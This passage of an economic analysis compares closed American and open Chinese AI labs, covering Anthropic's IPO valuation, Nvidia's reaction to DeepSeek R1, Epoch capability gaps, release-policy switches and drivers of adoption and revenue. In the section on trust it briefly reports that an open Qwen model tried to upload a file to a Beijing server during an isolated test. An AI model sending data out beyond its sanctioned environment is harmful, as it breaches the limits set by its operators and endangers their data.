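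The buyers also differ, partly because China limits how much money its residents can move abroad. Mainland investors can buy many Hong Kong shares through an official trading link, but they have few ways to buy Anthropic's. In January, investors who wanted shares in a company that mainly built large language models could choose only Z.ai or MiniMax, and very few of those shares were for sale. That scarcity could raise both share prices even if the companies' models didn't improve. American investors had a similar reason to pay a premium for Anthropic ten months later, since OpenAI hadn't listed.

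Market conditions also affect a company's first-day share price. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that American share indexes hit seven-month lows as Anthropic made its debut. Comparing its first-day gain with that of a company that listed in a rising market would understate investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic.

### Did the market react correctly to Chinese models?

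A share price that moves on the news of a model can at least show what investors think the model means. An analyst first has to remove the part of the move that the wider market explains:

unexplained change = actual change − (usual sensitivity × market change).

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $590 billion in value, more than half of the $1 trillion that Gul attributes to DeepSeek's breakthrough. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1% that day. If Nvidia usually moves one and a half times as much as the index, the wider market explains a fall of about 5%, leaving about 12 percentage points unexplained. Those 12 points probably understate DeepSeek's effect, because DeepSeek also helped pull down the index.

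The delay is odd if investors were responding to R1's technical merits, since anyone could have downloaded and tested the model during that week. Meanwhile, DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart, and the market may have reacted to that publicity as much as to the model.

Investors seem to have concluded that China had caught up, and they were partly right. R1 cut the capability gap from about 9.5 points to 3 on Epoch's revised scores, although the gap was growing again by the end of the year.

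Investors also feared that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips, but the sell-off was a poor predictor of that demand. Nvidia's revenue rose 65% to $215.9 billion in its 2026 financial year, which began on the day of the crash. Cheaper AI can increase demand for computing if people use much more of it, as they did on OpenRouter in 2026, when spending rose even though prices collapsed.

Nvidia's later share price is a less stable guide to whether the sell-off was justified. The company was worth about $3.5 trillion just before the crash and passed $5 trillion in October 2025, which made the sell-off look foolish. By the time Anthropic listed, Nvidia had fallen back to $3.6 trillion. Oreskovic points to a leadership shake-up at Nvidia and public opposition to data centres as sources of uncertainty in the AI boom that autumn. Neither had much to do with R1, so the November 2026 price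 doesn't show that investors were right to sell in January 2025.

The stock market's reaction to Kimi K3 is harder to test because its developer had no publicly traded shares. Z.ai and MiniMax were listed, but the six-month lock-ups on their cornerstone investors' shares ended around 8 and 9 July 2026, a week before K3's release. A fall in either company's share price that month could have come from competition from K3, sales of the newly tradable shares, or both.

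Two valuations of Anthropic provide a test over a longer period. In May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion, including the $65 billion they had just invested. The November offer price implied a fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion, or about $1.39 trillion without the new money from the base offering and the private sale. If the May figure was also fully diluted, as such figures usually are, the existing business gained about 44% in value between the two dates.

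So investors evidently did not conclude that K3 had made Anthropic's models worthless. Later evidence supports them, since K3 trailed the leading American models on hard tests and Anthropic's run-rate kept rising. But Anthropic also released new models and signed up new customers over those six months, and its valuation might have risen further without K3. The two prices therefore can't be used to measure how much revenue cheaper Chinese models took away.

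### What to read in a prospectus

The audited accounts deserve far more weight than the share price, but it helps to check which years they cover. An American company's auditor normally checks interim figures less thoroughly than annual ones. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so most of the sales that attracted investors fall in the less thoroughly checked period.

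Anthropic's small operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 deserves more weight than its headline loss of $42 billion for 2025. Tangermann cites the 2025 loss and calls the company "nowhere near profitable."

Long-term commitments can tell an investor more about the future than past losses can, and Anthropic's are the hardest test in its prospectus of whether closed release can pay for itself. Singh puts the company's computing and infrastructure commitments at about $901 billion. The IPO and the private sale together raised $117.6 billion, or 13% of that. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers, lenders or more share sales, which will be harder if open-weight competitors force its prices down.

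The risk section needs a more sceptical reading, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and rarely say how likely each one is. In its risk section, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning matters, but it is harder to weigh than a risk with a sum, a date or a named supplier attached.

The sections on voting rights show who can change Anthropic's strategy. Singh describes a structure that keeps control away from ordinary shareholders. If they believed the company would earn more by publishing its weights, they could sell their shares, but they couldn't force it to publish.

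## Separating the effect of release method from the effect of country

American labs earn far more than Chinese labs, and closed models earn far more than open ones. These are largely the same observation, because most leading American models are closed and most leading Chinese models are open. Journalists often treat the two comparisons as interchangeable. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that China's open-weight models were four months behind American ones, but the figure came from Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month gap between open and closed models.

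If Chinese models attract users because their weights are public, American labs may have to publish weights to win those users back, but if users came for low prices, American labs can cut prices and keep their models closed.

### Epoch's open–closed gap

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the ECI. It later estimated a lag of four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026, with a gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). The first estimate covers almost three years and the second only five months, so the extra month is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

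To allow for errors in the scores, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of its benchmark results. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and if Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger still, because open models do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs have unreleased models.

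Epoch found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, but it used a stricter rule, so that average isn't comparable with the four-month figure. Under the stricter rules, open models trailed by six months in early 2026, and Chinese models by about the same.

Epoch AI notes that the gap between the countries closely resembles the gap between open and closed models, and finds this unsurprising given how U.S. and Chinese developers release their models. In early 2026 the two gaps were almost the same measurement, because the best open-weight model was also the best Chinese model on at least 128 of the 148 days in Epoch's later analysis. That model was first DeepSeek-V3.2, then Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and finally Kimi K2.6. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.6-Plus was the best Chinese model for at most 20 days.

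### Comparing models within each country

A comparison of open and closed models from the same country removes the effect of country. There are now well-known models of all four kinds:

| | Open weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Muse Spark Open (Meta), Gemma (Google), Nemotron (Nvidia) | GPT-6 (OpenAI), Muse Wonder (Meta), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic) |
| China | Qwen3.8 (Alibaba), Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot), V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek), GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba), Doubao (ByteDance), Hunyuan (Tencent), ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) |

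The most useful companies are those with models in both columns, because their open and closed models come from largely the same staff, data and computing centres. OpenAI released the open gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Alibaba published Qwen3-235B-Thinking on 25 July and began selling the closed Qwen3-Max on 24 September. These were their ECI scores in Epoch's comparison of the two countries:

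| | Open model | Closed model | Closed minus open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 139.6 | 150.0 | 10.4 |
| Alibaba | 145.3 | 145.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI minus Alibaba | −5.6 | 4.7 | |

OpenAI's closed model was far better than its open one, while Alibaba's two models were level. OpenAI led Alibaba by 4.7 points among the closed models and trailed by 5.6 among the open ones. In this table, then, neither American models nor closed models were always better.

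Publishing a model can't make it less capable, since the file is the same before and after. The 10-point difference at OpenAI must therefore come from the company's choice of which model to publish. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 13 times as much computation as training gpt-oss-120b. Google made a similar choice in March 2025, when it released the open Gemma 3 and the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma 3 scored 13 points lower.

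Alibaba's tie is less certain, because Qwen3-Max's score is so imprecise that the true difference could be several points in either direction. The two models also differed in ways other than release method, and those differences may have cancelled out. Qwen3-Max took about three times as much computation to train, but Epoch scored its Instruct version, which doesn't reason at length before answering, while the open model does. The overall pattern is the same in Epoch's later scores, which put the open Qwen model 0.9 points ahead and reduce OpenAI's difference to 9.2 points.

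Pairs of Chinese models from 2026 also show no clear advantage for closed models. The open Kimi K2.6 and a preview of Alibaba's closed Qwen3.6-Max both came out on 20 April. Kimi scored 151.6 and Qwen scored 150.2, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Stan reports that in November, Alibaba's charts showed its closed Qwen4-Max scoring 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 scoring 67.2. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.6. Alibaba had no motive to make Kimi look good, so this result is more credible than most scores developers publish, though it covers only one kind of work.

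Muse Spark shows how much one company's decision can change the open–closed gap. Meta released the model on 8 April 2026 only as a service, and Epoch scored it at 155.1. At the end of that month, the best closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4 and the best open one was Kimi K2.6, so the open–closed gap was 7.8 points. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights at once, that gap would have been 4.2 points, even though every model would have been equally capable and the gap between the countries would still have been 7.8.

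### How much does computing power explain?

Differences in training computation explain part of the pattern. The most informative example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from July 2024. In Epoch's October 2025 analysis, it scored 128.1, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and two points behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, an open model released a month earlier, scored 125.5. Meta used about 13 times as much computation to train its model as Alibaba did, and may have used more than Anthropic, though Epoch calls its estimate for Claude speculative. At least in 2024, a lab with enough computing power could evidently release an open-weight model close to the frontier.

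OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking took almost the same amount of computation to train, but Qwen scored 5.6 points higher. OpenAI may have put less effort into a model it planned to give away, or cared more about making it cheap to run, since gpt-oss has about half as many parameters. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that American labs are simply better at training models.

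Computation alone is also a poor predictor of a model's score. Epoch estimates that xAI used roughly 100 times as much computation for Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The two models came out within three weeks of each other in July 2025, and Grok scored only about two points higher on this index. Epoch's figure for Grok is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, the extra computation made little difference to the score.

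### Labs that change their policy

Another approach is to compare a lab before and after it changes its release policy, since the lab and the country stay the same. *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, an April 2026 article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, argues that Chinese labs were closing their models because they needed money. Alibaba had just launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services, and Z.ai was doing the same with GLM-5-Turbo. Digital Today pointed out that the previous Omni model had been open.

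The predicted retreat from open release was only partial. By June, Alibaba was the only major Chinese lab on AI-Radar's list whose latest model line was unavailable for download, though the list omits ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 that month. In the 30 days from 27 July, four Chinese labs published the weights of large models, including Alibaba, which released Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters (Park). But in November Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, a model of the same size.

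Baidu has also moved in both directions. Stanford HAI says it gave up a closed strategy and began publishing some of its flagship models, but ChinaTalk lists its newer ERNIE 5.0 as closed.

In the United States, Meta published its Llama models for years, then sold Muse Spark as a service. In August 2026 it released a new open-weight model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models so they could compete better with Chinese ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Muse Spark Open followed in October. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) calls this a reversal, but Meta kept its most capable model, Muse Wonder, closed.

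OpenAI's gpt-oss fits the same description, since the company published a model much weaker than the one it was about to sell. Nvidia differs because free models, such as its own Nemotron, help it sell chips.

### Openness as the choice of a lab that is behind

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs won attention in 2023 and 2024 with models that were worse than the best American ones but open to varying degrees. It adds that an open model attracts more notice than a closed one nobody wants to pay for. If labs mainly open the models they can't sell at a high price, open models will trail closed ones even if openness doesn't harm research.

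If every lab were equally good and each published the weights of its best model exactly four months after the model went on sale, open models would always be four months behind closed ones, even though no lab was behind another. Meta waited longer than that, publishing a version of Muse Spark just over six months after the original release.

Alibaba has switched often enough for a rough test. This table compares each of its main models with the best Chinese model from another lab at the time:

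| Alibaba's model | Position on the ECI | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | Ahead of DeepSeek-R1, 145.8 to 142.2 | Published |
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | Ahead of DeepSeek-R1, 144.9 to 142.2 | Private |
| Qwen3.5, February 2026 | Behind Kimi K2.5, 146.1 to 148.2 | Published |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, March 2026 | Ahead of Kimi K2.5, 149.1 to 148.2 | Private |
| Qwen3.7-Max, by mid-2026 | Ahead of all others until Kimi K3 | Private |
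| Qwen3.8, August 2026 | About a point behind Kimi K3 | Published |

Five of the six releases in the table fit the rule that Alibaba publishes models when it is behind and sells them when it is ahead. The exception is Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which Alibaba published while well ahead of its Chinese rivals. The table omits the preview of Qwen3.6-Max because Kimi K2.6 overtook it the day it came out. If each release had been decided by a coin toss, at least five would fit the rule about one time in nine, and several of the leads are smaller than the errors in the scores. The evidence is therefore only suggestive and covers one company, and a need for revenue could have produced the same pattern.

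Video generation fits the rule better. ChinaTalk counts ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 among the globally competitive models. Foreign customers would pay for these models, and the companies kept them closed.

Moonshot is the most important exception. It published the weights of Kimi K3, even though K3 was the best Chinese model on the ECI by a wide margin. But businesses and other large-scale users need a commercial licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Epoch lists the previous flagship, Kimi K2.6, as free of such restrictions, but lists the older and weaker Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted, so it is unclear whether Moonshot is tightening its licences as its models improve.

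The risk policy that DeepSeek briefly posted in December 2026 would have had a similar effect, though its aim was safety rather than sales. A lab can therefore close its best models for reasons other than money, and an outsider who sees only the release can't tell why.

Openness could still be a cause of success. A lab may release its models openly because it is behind, and then gain users, outside improvements and recruits as a result. Evidence on capability can't settle whether this happens, because these benefits would appear first in adoption.

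### Why do people use Chinese models?

In October 2026 an AI investor told Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* that Chinese models were gaining ground abroad as more companies turned to open-source alternatives. That may be true, but the same companies might have switched to a closed Chinese model at the same price. Each of the main explanations makes a different prediction:

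| Explanation for Chinese adoption | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Open weights | Use of a model jumps when its weights appear, even if the price stays the same |
| Price | Closed models that are equally cheap gain users equally fast |
| Shortage of computing power | Labs publish less once they can serve all their customers |
| Number of competing labs | China's combined share is high although no single lab's share is unusual |
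| State policy | Labs open or close their models after official support changes |

Price is the explanation with the best evidence so far. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna climbed to second place on OpenRouter in the weeks after an 80% price cut, with no change in release method or country. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that Chinese labs have also kept prices low as their models have grown. Low prices don't require open weights. An analysis cited by Stan puts the closed Qwen4-Max's output price 91% below GPT-6 Astra's.

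But price and openness aren't fully separate explanations, because a developer that expects independent hosts to undercut it may set a low price from the start. In that case, an analysis that treats price as a competing explanation will underestimate the effect of openness. The useful comparison is between the price of an open model and the price its developer would have charged if it had kept the weights private, but nobody can observe the second price directly.

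The computing explanation fits the difference between Chinese companies quite well. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu run large data centres, can serve many customers themselves, and keep their top language models closed. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are smaller and publish theirs. But large companies also have existing sales forces and need less publicity, so the same split would appear even if computing power made no difference. The American start-ups OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their best models closed, but they have far more money to rent computing power than the Chinese start-ups do.

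Gul emphasises the number of competitors. Only three American companies compete at the frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. LongCat 2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, was among the top three models on OpenRouter by the end of June 2026, the month it was released. If each lab released a major model every four months, three labs would average less than one release a month, and a dozen would average three. OpenRouter's customers move quickly to new models, so frequent releases alone could raise China's share. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek alone had more than half of all open-weight tokens in November.

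State policy looks like a weaker explanation for why Chinese labs release open models. China's latest five-year plan, approved in March 2026, promises to promote open source, but ChinaTalk notes that the passage isn't specifically about AI and that the government hasn't followed it with money for open models. Alibaba switched to closed release for its new models only weeks after the plan was approved. Official praise may still make it awkward for a Chinese company to abandon open release completely. Policy would deserve more of the credit if the government introduced a large subsidy for published weights and several labs then opened their flagship models within months.

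### Why do American labs earn more?

Closed release is only one possible cause of a lab's revenue, and capability is probably the best supported. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, while Anthropic's kept rising. Both companies are American and sell closed models, so neither country nor release method can explain the difference. Prices and sales contracts also changed that autumn, so the comparison is rough, but a lab evidently can't rely on exclusivity if customers don't value what it sells.

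American labs also have better sales networks, especially through the large cloud companies. Muse Spark Open will help show how much this matters, because Meta offers its weights through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Chen. If it wins large customers that an equally capable Chinese model on the same services can't, the sales network isn't the reason.

The reason might then be trust. Stan reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. A customer who runs the weights on its own machines can block such a connection but may decide that an American model is less trouble. To measure the effect of trust, an analyst could compare what customers pay for American and Chinese open models of similar quality on the same American host. A persistent premium for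 the American model would point to trust rather than release method, because both models would be open.

Capital is another large difference between the two countries. ChinaTalk estimates that Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investor SoftBank, has put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. It also estimates that the Gulf states have invested about $15 billion in Anthropic and OpenAI and about $100 million in MiniMax and Z.ai. Capital helps a lab by paying for computing power and covering years of losses, but investors also prefer companies that already have high revenue, so capital is partly a result of success. If a Chinese lab raised tens of billions of dollars and its sales caught up only afterwards, capital would look more like a cause.

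American and Chinese labs also sell in different markets. Anthropic has cut off customers in China, which it estimated cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to ChinaTalk. Chinese labs are partly protected from foreign competition at home, but ChinaTalk notes that AI doesn't seem to have made business software any easier to sell there. A Chinese lab could therefore earn little at home whether or not it published its weights.

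The best way to isolate the effect of closed release on revenue would be to compare what Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu earn from their closed models with what Moonshot and Z.ai earn from their open ones. If the closed models earned far more for the same amount of use, exclusivity would explain much of the American lead in revenue, but if they earned about as little, most of that lead would have to come from something else. The large companies don't publish figures detailed enough to make this comparison.

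### One model before and after publication

When a lab sells a model before publishing its weights, comparing use before and after publication isolates the effect of release method better than comparing different labs, because the model, developer and country stay the same. Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way, but it published the weights less than two weeks after it began selling the model, and it stopped accepting new subscribers during that time. Any increase in use after publication could have come from customers it had been turning away.

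MiniMax's M4 should be easier to study, because the company planned to leave some weeks between the launch and the publication of the weights. Qwen4-Max makes a reasonable control. It is also a new Chinese model, its size is similar, and Alibaba has kept it closed. An analyst could then estimate

effect of publication ≈ growth in M4's use / growth in Qwen4-Max's use,

with each model's growth measured as its tokens in the month after M4's publication divided by its tokens in the month before.

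Suppose, with invented numbers, that M4's use rises from 10 trillion tokens a week to 18 trillion, while Qwen4-Max's rises from 5 trillion to 6 trillion. M4's use has grown by a factor of 1.8 and Qwen4-Max's by 1.2, so publication would have raised M4's use by about 50%. In practice, a price cut or a rival release in the same weeks could distort the comparison. OpenRouter's data would also exclude use of M4 on private machines.

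The analyst should record prices and MiniMax's own sales over the same period. If use rises mainly at independent hosts that charge less, open release will have increased use by lowering the price. If MiniMax's sales fall at the same time, the model will have gained users at MiniMax's expense. A rise in both use and sales would be the best evidence yet that a lab can profit from publishing a flagship model.
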